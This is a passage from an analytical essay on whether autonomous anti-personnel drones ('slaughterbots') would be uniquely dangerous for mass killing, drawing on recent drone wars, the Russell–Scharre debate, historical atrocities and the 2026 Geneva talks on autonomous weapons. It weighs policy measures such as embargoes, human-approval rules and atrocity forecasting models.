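| Ukraine, 2025 | Missiles, bombs, artillery and long-range drones; short-range drones caused 23% | Drone pilots' cameras, in the short-range attacks | 577 of 2,514 from short-range drones | Cost: cheap enough to use on one person. No saving in headcount |
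| Gaza, 2023–2025 | Bombs and shells | Surveillance data, software and analysts | Over 70,000, including fighters | Headcount: fewer analysts, the same pilots |

The death tolls can't be compared precisely between wars because the standards of proof differ so much. Drone deaths may also be easier to confirm than others, since a strike on a market leaves witnesses and wreckage, while a family starving under siege may leave neither. Drones could therefore account for a larger share of confirmed deaths in Sudan than of all deaths there.

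Nobody has published a count of the people who took part in the killing in any of these wars, so the headcount answer is mostly untested, apart from what Israeli officers have told journalists about analysts. These wars also include no clear case of an attacker turning to drones because its own soldiers refused to kill civilians.

Choosing wars because many civilians died in them also makes drones look more dangerous than they are. Azerbaijan used drones heavily in its 2020 war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the drones did much to help it win. Amnesty International counted about 150 civilian deaths across both sides.

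As of early December 2026, nobody had confirmed a mass killing by fully autonomous weapons. In the four wars, people steered the short-range drones or set the destinations of long-range ones, and in Gaza they approved the strikes that software proposed. The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons had hunted down retreating fighters there the year before. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which can attack without an operator, but did not establish that the weapon had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

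## Judging whether slaughterbots are uniquely dangerous

The claim that weapons like those in the film *Slaughterbots* are uniquely dangerous is still a forecast. The nearest events so far are two small attacks in Ukraine. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a report that, around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones that cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input, killing at least two soldiers. In July 2026 an experimental AI-controlled Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine has documented. The drone's operators had programmed it to destroy fuel tanks and had no link to it in flight (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI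 Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026).

### The film and the claim

Russell made the film because he thought officials did not understand his warnings. He told Crowder (2017) that a very senior American defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world, which was not Russell's concern. The film, about eight minutes long, premiered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017. Russell's essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes its two storylines. In one, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces, and boasts that $25 million worth of them can wipe out half a city. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries.

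The drones in the film are computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador at the meeting called it science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

Russell's main estimate, given to a committee of the Dutch parliament in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (2019), is that one container truck or cargo aircraft could carry roughly a million lethal weapons, perhaps with two or three operators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that one large aircraft hangar could hold an insect-sized drone for every person on Earth.

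Both are estimates of volume, which matters least. A million rifle cartridges weigh about 16 tonnes and also fit in one container, but nobody calls that container a weapon of mass destruction, because firing them at a million victims takes a great many people. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), human operators limit a weapon because each can control only one drone, decides at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. Russell claims that autonomy removes all these limits at once.

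The strongest version of the claim is that a few people could launch enough slaughterbots to kill a city's population, or only the part of it they wanted dead. The buildings would survive, and the victims' allies might never learn whom to blame. Russell adds that nuclear weapons have a threshold that no state has crossed since 1945, while slaughterbot attacks could grow gradually from 100 deaths to 100,000. Once armies had made the weapons in bulk, anybody could buy them.

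Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, sees few obstacles to building slaughterbots. He argues that a drone for killing civilians is easier to build than one for the battlefield, which has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and damage armoured vehicles. He thinks ethics and the military's other priorities are holding slaughterbots back more than engineering is.

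The claim has five parts, and any of them could be true without the others:

- A few people could kill a very large number.
- The weapons could select victims by group.
- They would do little damage to property.
- Investigators would struggle to trace the attacker.
- The weapons would spread to small groups.

### Scharre's four doubts

Paul Scharre published a critique in IEEE Spectrum a month after the film came out. He agreed that the technology existed, but thought the story rested on four assumptions that were questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody has an effective defence, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints these assumptions.

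Russell, Max Tegmark, and their Future of Life Institute colleagues Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn answered Scharre in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued mainly that scale follows logically from autonomy, because if nobody has to supervise each weapon, a few people can launch any number. Scharre responded, in a reply excerpted by CNAS (2018), that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible and disagreed largely about sociology and politics. He was right, so the drone wars since 2022 are a useful test because they show what governments and armed groups do when small lethal drones become available.

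Russell expects major powers to mass-produce slaughterbots for their armies, after which the weapons reach the arms market. His forecast doesn't depend on a government building drones in bulk to kill civilians, which Scharre doubted would happen. Ukraine said it made about two million drones in 2024, and Russia about 1.5 million. Nearly all were for the battlefield, but Russian crews around Kherson used the same kind of drone to hunt cyclists and pedestrians. Drones built for battle can therefore be used to kill civilians even if nobody planned that when building them.

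The mass-produced drones are not slaughterbots, though, because most still have a pilot and they carry enough explosive to damage a vehicle. Nine years after the film, no government is publicly known to have made small, fully autonomous anti-personnel drones in bulk. A sceptic who made the same point in 2020 took it as a sign that the weapons were not so easy to make or so useful. Choussat argues that most countries have no motive to make them, since armies want weapons that discriminate. Both could be right, and either explanation would support Scharre's view.

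**Defences.** Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that chicken wire could stop the film's drones. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he knew of no effective defence against large swarms. Since then, armies have stopped very large numbers of drones with jamming, nets, guns and other drones. Choussat reports that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. Ukraine's air force usually claimed to stop about four in five of Russia's long-range drones in 2025, and Ukraine began using cheap interceptor drones in large numbers.

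If defenders stop 75 percent of the drones, an attacker has to launch four for each one that gets through. If they stop 95 percent, the attacker has to launch twenty, so improving a good defence can matter more than building a mediocre one.

The record is less reassuring for fully autonomous weapons, because jamming, the most important defence so far, works by breaking the link between drone and pilot. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable already avoid it. Lasers are another defence and cost pennies per shot, according to Naval Gazing (2025), but they reach less than 10 km, take time to destroy each drone and work badly in poor weather. Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, pointed out that a city needs cheaper and gentler defences than a military convoy does, since a stray round may hit a resident. Ukraine has hung nets over miles of road,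 but Choussat doubts that nets could seal off a whole city.

Scharre and his critics mostly pictured terrorists attacking a rich country, whose government would pay for defences. In a mass atrocity, the government is often the attacker. It will not put up nets to protect the people it wants to kill from drones, and it may confiscate any nets they put up themselves.

**Control over spread.** Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but that nobody could stop people from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. His critics sometimes miss this distinction. Russell compared the problem with chemical weapons, whose recipes are easy to find. He told Crowder that the important thing is that a treaty has kept countries from producing them in bulk.

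Scharre was right about crude weapons. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia ran on an Nvidia minicomputer. Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is available through resale markets. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites reports that drug cartels have adopted advanced drone technology and that cartel members slipped into Ukraine for training.

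He was too optimistic about military weapons, at least in the case of militias. The RSF in Sudan acquired long-range drones, and UN investigators found signs that outsiders had supplied the group in breach of an arms embargo. Arguments about the black market don't cover this route, because a government can give a militia weapons directly.

**Large attacks by terrorists.** In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, his last contribution to the debate, Scharre (2018) mentioned two recent attacks, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker. He predicted more and larger attacks, with increasing autonomy, but doubted that non-state groups would carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

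That forecast has held up well. One of the deadliest such attacks killed at least 89 people at a military academy graduation in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. Rebel groups have used drones in many other places, but no non-state group is known to have killed a thousand people with them in a single attack. Even Ukraine's state security service needed more than 18 months to prepare its 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases.

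### Kallenborn and the weapons-of-mass-destruction label

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, wants the US government to class armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He defines a swarm as drones that work together, not just many drones flying at once. He argues in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, that swarms can grow past any threshold for mass casualties, such as one thousand deaths. He also argues that they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that humans are less able to supervise them as the number of drones grows.

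In the Future of Life Institute conversation *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn also worries that because drones in a swarm share information, one that mistakes a civilian for a soldier could pass the mistake to 10,000 others.

Kallenborn's evidence on scale is thin. He cites displays in which Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and says the larger group could certainly cause mass casualties if it carried bombs. But drones in a light show follow planned paths through an empty sky and don't have to find anybody. His closest real example is the attack on the Russian base in Syria, and he concedes that outsiders don't know how much damage it did. Swarming had still not fully matured in late 2026, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

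The term "weapon of mass destruction" also has no settled definition. Kallenborn mentions a review that found twenty definitions within the US government alone. If a weapon qualifies because a large enough number of them can kill a thousand people, rifles qualify too. Separating swarms from rifles requires another criterion, and the best candidate is Russell's, the number of people an attacker needs for each death.

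Kallenborn and Russell disagree about whether swarms can select their victims, which matters a great deal for genocide. Russell warns that swarms could pick out and kill all the men in a city or all members of a religious group. Kallenborn's case rests partly on swarms being unable to do this. Both can be right if the weapon sorts people by crude, visible traits. A camera may be able to pick out adult men fairly well but be unable to distinguish the soldiers among them.

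### The case made to people worried about catastrophe

In November 2020, the Future of Life Institute published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay for people who study catastrophic risks. Many of them thought autonomous weapons were a minor issue next to advanced AI or pandemics. The essay gives three reasons to think otherwise: an agreement on these weapons would be practice for governing much more powerful AI, some of the weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, and they could make wars more likely, including nuclear war.

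The most useful part of the essay is its definition of a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths without much support, such as an army to command. The essay then estimates the cost per death. A mass-produced slaughterbot might cost $100, and if half succeed and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, and the $25 million in the film would kill about 62,500 people, half of a city of 125,000.

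The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drones succeed. If defences cut that to one in twenty, each death would cost $4,000 and 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million. Many states could still afford that, but almost no terrorist group could.

The essay uses bigger numbers in its argument about war, citing estimates that a war between nuclear powers has a 0.5 to 20 percent chance of happening over the next few decades and would kill one to seven billion people. Raising that chance by a tenth would therefore add between 500,000 and about 150 million expected deaths. This argument concerns accidents and escalation, so it adds little to a judgement about deliberate killing of civilians.

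The more relevant passage lists what usually stops one person from killing another: technical difficulty, fear of being caught, physical risk and moral aversion. A programmable weapon reduces all of these. The essay also suggests that choosing their victims would ease attackers' consciences, because they could tell themselves that only people who deserved it had died. That fits what is known about perpetrators, who have rarely thought of their victims as innocent.

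A reader commenting on the essay argued that small drones cannot fly far, that most people in a city are indoors at any time, and that the rest would take shelter once the alarm spread. The reader also argued that producing hundreds of thousands of armed drones is a big industrial project beyond any terrorist group, and that it is unrealistic to expect an army to build them and then lose them to terrorists. Drones might even save lives overall, in the reader's view. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars between or within states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years.

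The practical objections are strong for a terrorist group attacking a city in peacetime but much weaker for a government, which can keep sending drones, force people to come out for food and block help from arriving. The 25 percent figure is a guess, and the wars since 2022 cast doubt on it.

### Other ways to kill very many people

None of this shows that slaughterbots would be uniquely dangerous. People have killed on an enormous scale by other means, and slaughterbots should be compared with those.

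| Means | Few people needed? | Can it select a group? | Does property survive? | Open to a small group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and machetes | No | Yes, with local knowledge | Yes | For small massacres |
| Bombing from aircraft | Fairly few | Only by place | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Very few to launch | Only by place | No | No |
| Contagious disease | Yes | No | Yes | Attempts have failed so far |
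| Deprivation | Many, but few kill directly | If the group lives apart | Mostly | Only with control of territory |
| Slaughterbots, if they worked as claimed | Yes | By what a sensor can detect | Yes | In small numbers |

Bombing had already cut the number of killers per victim by 1945. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. Each plane carried eleven men, so more than 30 people died for each airman. Five months later, one plane with a crew of twelve dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and as many as 140,000 people had died by the end of the year. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had employed about 125,000 people at its peak. They did their work beforehand, most without knowing its purpose, and a slaughterbot factory might operate the same way.

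An attack with a contagious disease needs even fewer people, because the victims spread it. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century without any attacker. But a disease can spread across borders and ethnic lines, so it is a poor weapon for a perpetrator who lives next to the group they want to destroy. Choussat makes the same point about deterrence, and adds that chemical weapons are too hard to spread over a whole city. He thinks swarms would be deadly enough to threaten a city and easy enough to confine to it.

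People who write about slaughterbots most often leave out the comparison with killing by deprivation. Germany held about 5.7 million Soviet prisoners of war during the Second World War, and more than three million of them died, mostly of hunger, disease and exposure. About two million were dead by February 1942, eight months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. They died at a rate of more than 8,000 a day, faster than the killing in Rwanda by most estimates. The guards also shot many prisoners, but mostly they only had to keep unarmed men inside a fence and not feed them.

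The famine in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933 killed roughly four million people. Officials and activists took the grain, and the police blocked starving peasants from leaving. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended genocide, but they agree that the famine took few weapons. Hunger and lack of medical care also killed most of the civilians who died in the Tigray war.

Killing by deprivation often takes many people to hold a perimeter and seize food stores, but they don't have to kill anyone at close range. A soldier who turns back a flour truck at a roadblock can tell himself he is enforcing a rule, so he has less reason to refuse. A blockade therefore gives its organisers much of what campaigners fear autonomous weapons would provide, which is a way to kill people without needing soldiers who are willing to do it face to face.

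Slaughterbots would leave property about as intact as a famine or a massacre with rifles does. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide promised attackers their victims' houses and land, and could keep that promise. Slaughterbots would therefore have an advantage only over bombs in preserving property.

Slaughterbots would not be especially hard to trace, either. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered the drone's computer and could read its unencrypted object-recognition software. A careful attacker would encrypt the software, but a mass killing would leave thousands of wrecked drones, and only a few governments could have made that many. Small attacks are harder to trace, and nobody has ever admitted to the one in Homs. Germs can be harder still. After somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and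 journalists in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect, who died before trial.

Proving intent may be harder than finding the sender. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone chose a category of target rather than particular victims, and asks who intended the deaths. In a genocide, however, the category would be the evidence of intent, because a target description that named an ethnic group would show it more plainly than most of past perpetrators' written orders.

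Other weapons share nearly every property on the list. If slaughterbots are unique, it is because they might one day let a few people kill on a large scale while selecting victims within a mixed population, which no existing method allows. Bombs kill everyone in a place. Blockades can target a group only when its members live apart or have been forced to, as the Germans forced Jews into the Warsaw ghetto. People with machetes can single out one family in a street, but killing on a large scale this way takes many people.

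### Identity cards, neighbours and cameras

Whether slaughterbots could single out members of a group depends on how well a machine can tell who belongs to it. In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, killers at roadblocks asked for identity cards that recorded each holder's ethnicity. The Belgian colonial administration had introduced the cards in the 1930s, and the Rwandan government still issued them in 1994. If a traveller had no card, the killers often judged by appearance, and some Hutu were killed because they looked like the stereotype of a Tutsi. In the hills, the killers seldom needed cards because neighbours and local officials knew every family.

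A slaughterbot's camera could not see whether a Rwandan was Hutu or Tutsi, because that depended on the father's registered identity. Killers in Rwanda relied on identity cards and neighbours to identify Tutsi, and the RSF gunmen in El Fasher had to ask people their tribe.

When the targeted group is small, even a fairly accurate classifier marks many people outside it. In a city of a million people with a minority of 100,000, software that classifies 90 percent of each group correctly would mark 90,000 members of the minority and 90,000 other people, so half of the victims would come from the majority. At 99 percent accuracy, it would mark 99,000 members of the minority and 9,000 other people. Perpetrators have tolerated mistakes before, but a regime that depends on the majority's support could hardly kill one member of the majority for each intended victim.

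Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, argues that selecting targets by face, clothing or other sensor data could lead to ethnic cleansing and genocide, and that facial recognition makes more mistakes with minorities. Those mistakes don't remove the risk of genocide, because a perpetrator may not care about confusing members of the targeted group with one another, though errors outside the group would cause trouble.

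Selecting targets by sex and age works much better. Russell's example in Issues in Science and Technology is killing all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, and cameras could probably already come close to identifying that group. Bosnian Serb forces separated men and boys from the others at Srebrenica, and the RSF did the same outside El Fasher.

The best substitute for an identity card is a list of names with photographs. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that police in China were using facial recognition to look for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The government also keeps detailed records on them. Software could match faces to those records, which it does far better than guessing ethnicity. But officials have to compile the records first. A regime that has a good register has already solved the hardest part of selection, and if it has no drones it can give the list to policemen,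 as Rwanda's did.

Informers still have one advantage over cameras, because a neighbour may know about a hiding place under the floor. But a neighbour may also lie to protect the people hiding, and many Tutsi survived because neighbours did this.

### Three kinds of attacker

The danger differs a lot from one attacker to another, so a single verdict on slaughterbots is of little use.

**A state killing a minority** usually already has the police, soldiers, records and control of the roads it needs, and it can starve victims who live apart. Slaughterbots could speed up searches and make the organisers less dependent on local officials. In Rwanda, Butare's prefect resisted the genocide, but the government got round him in under two weeks. A faster weapon would matter most if outsiders were about to intervene. Otherwise the state's decision to kill matters far more than its choice of weapon,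 because several existing methods already work.

Slaughterbots would come closest to being uniquely dangerous if used by a ruler facing mass protest. Soldiers do refuse to fire on crowds, and rulers have fallen when soldiers refused. Telling people apart is the weapon's worst technical problem, but the ruler doesn't need to do that with protesters gathered in the open. The protesters would also have few defences.

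There are still reasons to doubt that slaughterbots are uniquely dangerous. Iran's rulers killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 with forces they had recruited for loyalty, so they had little need for autonomous weapons. A ruler without such forces could often use piloted drones and a few hundred loyal pilots, and full autonomy would help only if he could not find that many. He would also have to deal with the soldiers who had refused his orders and were still armed, and drones that can disperse a crowd may not be able to defeat an army that has changed sides.

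**A small group without popular support** gains the least from autonomy. Russell told Crowder that someone making only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that autonomy becomes necessary in the tens of thousands. Almost no such group could make that many. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists and ample money, but its attempts to use germs as weapons failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people at the time. This judgement would change if a group bought or inherited a state's arsenal, or if a government chose to supply one.

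### Compared with what?

Most mistakes about slaughterbots come from comparing them with nothing. If someone estimates that a government could kill 500,000 people with drones, it is tempting to say that the drones threaten 500,000 lives. The weapon's contribution is only the difference between that and what the same government would do without it:

added deaths = deaths with the new weapon − deaths with the next best means

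Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government with drones kills 500,000 people, but would have killed 490,000 without them, using rifles and hunger. The drones add 10,000 deaths, or 2 percent of the total. Now suppose a ruler could kill 5,000 protesters with drones but only 200 without them, because his army would refuse. The drones add 4,800 deaths, or 96 percent of the total. A weapon can therefore account for a larger share of the deaths in a smaller massacre.

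Russell himself told Breaking Defense that there are far cheaper ways than robot tanks to flatten a city or kill its inhabitants. The same is often true of slaughterbots for a government that has artillery and controls the food supply.

Drones should be compared with the next best means that the particular attacker could use. In the comments on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one writer argues that terrorists like truck attacks because they are simple. Such attacks can be deadly, and a man killed 86 people with a truck in Nice in 2016. Another commenter points out that a driver has to get into the country first. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, would find it very hard to drive trucks into Israel and much easier to send drones over the border. Trucks are therefore not an alternative for Hezbollah, and nearly all the harm its drones do to civilians should be counted as harm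 that drones made possible.

The next best alternative to a slaughterbot also changes over time. In 2017 the obvious one was a soldier with a rifle, but by 2026 it was a pilot with a $500 drone. That drone already has much of the reach that made the film frightening, so full autonomy would add less than it would have in 2017. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would also leave in place the piloted drones that have done nearly all of the killing so far.

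## Choosing measures that fit the constraint

In the vaccination example, the depot had 3,000 doses a day but the nurses could give only 1,200. A saboteur who blocked shipments would have no effect until they had stopped more than 60 percent of the vaccine, whereas each nurse they kept at home would immediately cut the total by 60 doses a day. Likewise, a measure to prevent mass killing helps at once if it tightens a binding limit, but if it tightens a slack one, it does nothing until it is severe enough to make that limit binding.

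### If the price of weapons binds

An arms embargo makes weapons scarcer, which does little to stop killers who need few of them or already have plenty. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, nearly six weeks into the genocide, when most of the victims were already dead. An embargo can also weaken the side under attack. The 1991 embargo on Yugoslavia hurt Bosnia's government more than the Bosnian Serbs, who had taken over much of the Yugoslav army's equipment.

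An embargo has a better chance against a group like the RSF, which depends on long-range drones. But outsiders have apparently broken the UN embargo that has covered Darfur since 2004, so putting pressure on the governments that supply the RSF would probably help more than banning more items.

Controls on components mostly raise prices. Conflict Armament Research took apart Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine in 2022 and found that American companies had made 82 percent of the parts it documented, although Iran had been under American sanctions for decades. Higher prices would hardly affect a state, but they still matter to a poor attacker. The group of fifty men with $200,000 could buy 400 small drones at $500 each, but only 200 if controls doubled the price. If defenders stopped three in four, 50 would get through instead of 100.

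Limits on the mass production of small anti-personnel drones, which Russell wants, would take effect before there were arsenals to steal or sell. The closest precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost ended. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) moved to leave because they feared invasion. Drones would be harder to limit than mines, because a factory making anti-vehicle drones could switch to anti-personnel ones. Inspectors would have to check warheads and software as well as count drones.

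### If the number of willing people binds

If a rule required a human decision for each attack, attackers would still need people who agree to kill. The rule would help more against repression than against genocide, because it limits attackers more when they have to act quickly. Suppose an operator must study each target for ten minutes. One operator could approve 24 attacks in four hours, so killing 5,000 protesters one at a time in an afternoon would take more than 200 operators. If the government had eleven days, ten operators working eight hours a day could approve the same number of attacks.

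The rule could become a formality, as the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza suggest. It can also be vague. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean one commander approving a whole operation.

A cap on the number of weapons each operator controls would work in a similar way. In the earlier example of 1,000 drones, a cap of five drones per operator would raise the number of people directing the weapons from one to 200, and the attacker's total from 201 to 400. The cap would be hard to verify because the ratio is a software setting, which an army could keep within the limit during exercises and change in an afternoon. No army is known to have accepted such a cap, so there is no record to judge it by.

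Legal protection for people who refuse is older, but its record is thin. In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a major in the German army, refused to keep working on a military software project because he thought it might support the invasion of Iraq. The army demoted him, but in 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court restored his rank and held that his freedom of conscience protected the refusal. The ruling is relevant to AI weapons because Pfaff was doing technical work far from any killing.

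Few of the states most likely to commit atrocities have courts like that, so protection abroad may matter more. In 2020, in the case of a Syrian who had fled conscription, the European Union's Court of Justice held that where an army routinely commits war crimes, there is a strong presumption that refusing to serve qualifies a person for refugee status. Nobody has measured whether such rulings lead more soldiers to desert. Tens of thousands of Syrians had deserted before the ruling, which suggests that most did not desert because of the prospect of asylum.

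The law could require suppliers to identify their customers and cut off any that attack civilians. This would work only on customers who depend on a continuing service, as Russian units depended on Starlink. The American memo of June 2026 runs counter to such a requirement.

Refusals have hindered killing most when they came from people in authority, so a country worried about its own future rulers might do more by dividing control of an automated force among several officials appointed by different institutions than by adding operators. The protection lasts only until a ruler replaces those officials, as the Rwandan government replaced Butare's prefect.

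### What the Geneva conference decided

Few armies will accept limits like these on their own, so campaigners have pursued a treaty. Since 2014 they have worked mostly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and adds a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records that the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up an expert group on autonomous weapons. The group spent the three years to 2026 drafting what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument". It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

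The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do with those elements. Members had proposed very different plans, which the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compiles from the conference papers.

| Plan | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
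| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | An "instrument" whose legal status remains open | 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group has two more years to write the instrument. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form, including whether the members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group must work by consensus, so any member can block that recommendation too.

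The official documents are better evidence of the outcome than of who caused it. 日本時事新聞 notes that the final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. The United States set out its position in a submission of 4 November, arguing that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits and that a non-binding text is easier to update. The fullest account of Russia's part is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty. He reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. A Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), gives a similar account and lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

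The number of states that wanted a treaty depends on the question:

- On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a draft resolution urging CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. The resolution did not settle whether the instrument should be binding.
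- The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Reuters put the number at around 100.
- Before the conference, over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August.

A clear majority wanted binding rules, but 163 is too high a count, and the count of 98 includes some states that were only open to the idea.

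The agreed elements would do only part of what the headcount argument requires. Under them, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them, states should use the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The elements do not cap the number of weapons per operator. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) thought the text fairly recorded what states agreed on, but that a treaty would need several more critical elements. It wants outright bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

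A ban on targeting people would come closest to addressing slaughterbots, but it might not cover their most dangerous use, by a ruler against unarmed protesters. The CCW governs armed conflict, and its amended first article excludes riots and similar disturbances, so the ruler could argue that the convention did not apply. States could give a new protocol a wider scope, but the proposals reported from Geneva concerned the laws of war.

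Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. Governments did that for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks disappointed them. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. It might still reduce the number of factories and sellers, which would help most against militias and poorer states that import their weapons.

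### If intent binds

Leaders can have a large number of drones without committing an atrocity if they have not decided to kill civilians. If leaders' intent is what limits mass killing, the most useful measures are those that keep leaders from deciding to kill, or stop them once they have.

Prosecution is meant to deter leaders from committing atrocities. The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments, and some rebel groups that wanted recognition, killed fewer civilians where the International Criminal Court was active. But the threat is weak when punishment comes two decades after the crime, as it did in Darfur. On 6 October 2025 the court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militias, for crimes committed there in 2003 and 2004. Twenty days later the RSF, which grew out of the Janjaweed, captured El Fasher and killed thousands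 of people.

Sanctions did not prevent the massacre either. The United States had sanctioned the RSF's leader and accused the group of genocide in January 2025, nine months earlier. Matthew Krain, a political scientist who studies how outsiders affect ongoing genocides, found that economic sanctions did not make them less deadly. Sanctions may work better on the governments and companies that supply the killers, because those suppliers have other interests to protect.

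Armed intervention has better evidence, though it is much more expensive. In an earlier study, Krain found that interventions reduced the killing when they opposed the perpetrators or helped the victims, but impartial ones did not. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied civil wars in Africa and found in 2013 that larger numbers of UN troops and police were associated with fewer killings of civilians, while unarmed observers did not help. Governments more often send peacekeepers to the worst wars, though some may go where the job is easier, which would make them look more effective than they are. The most common failure is that nobody sends them, as in Rwanda. Drones add a newer difficulty, because peacekeepers with rifles can guard a camp against gunmen but not against an air attack.

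Early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In June 2024, more than sixteen months before El Fasher fell, the Security Council demanded that the RSF end its siege of the city. Researchers published satellite images of the walls around the city while the RSF was still building them. Better forecasts would have changed little there because too few governments were willing to act. They are more valuable for countries that nobody is watching yet.

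### What the forecasting models leave out

Statistical forecasts of atrocity compare countries where mass killing began with similar countries where it did not. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) set the pattern. She took 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or to the mass murder of a political group. She then looked for conditions, measured a year before the killing, that separated the 35 from the rest, and settled on six:

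- severe political upheaval
- an earlier genocide or political mass murder
- a ruling elite with an ideology that excludes some group
- autocratic government
- a ruling elite drawn mostly from an ethnic minority
- little foreign trade

In Harff's model, the probability of genocide during such a crisis rises from about 3 percent when none of the factors is present to about 90 percent when all are. The model sorted 74 percent of the 126 cases correctly, only slightly better than the 72 percent (91 cases) that one would get right by always predicting "no genocide". But always predicting "no genocide" would miss every genocide, and the model caught most of them.

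The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, publishes an annual forecast for every large country. It defines a mass killing as an armed group deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. Its model uses about thirty variables, including population, infant mortality, coup attempts, restrictions on movement and past mass killing. Elastic-net regression shrinks the weight of any variable that does little to improve the forecast, often to zero, which keeps the model from fitting chance correlations in past data.

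The project reports that about two in three countries that suffered a new mass killing had ranked in its top 30. Only one or two countries suffer a new mass killing in a typical year, so roughly one of those 30 will. A high rank is therefore enough reason to send analysts to a country, but not enough to send troops.

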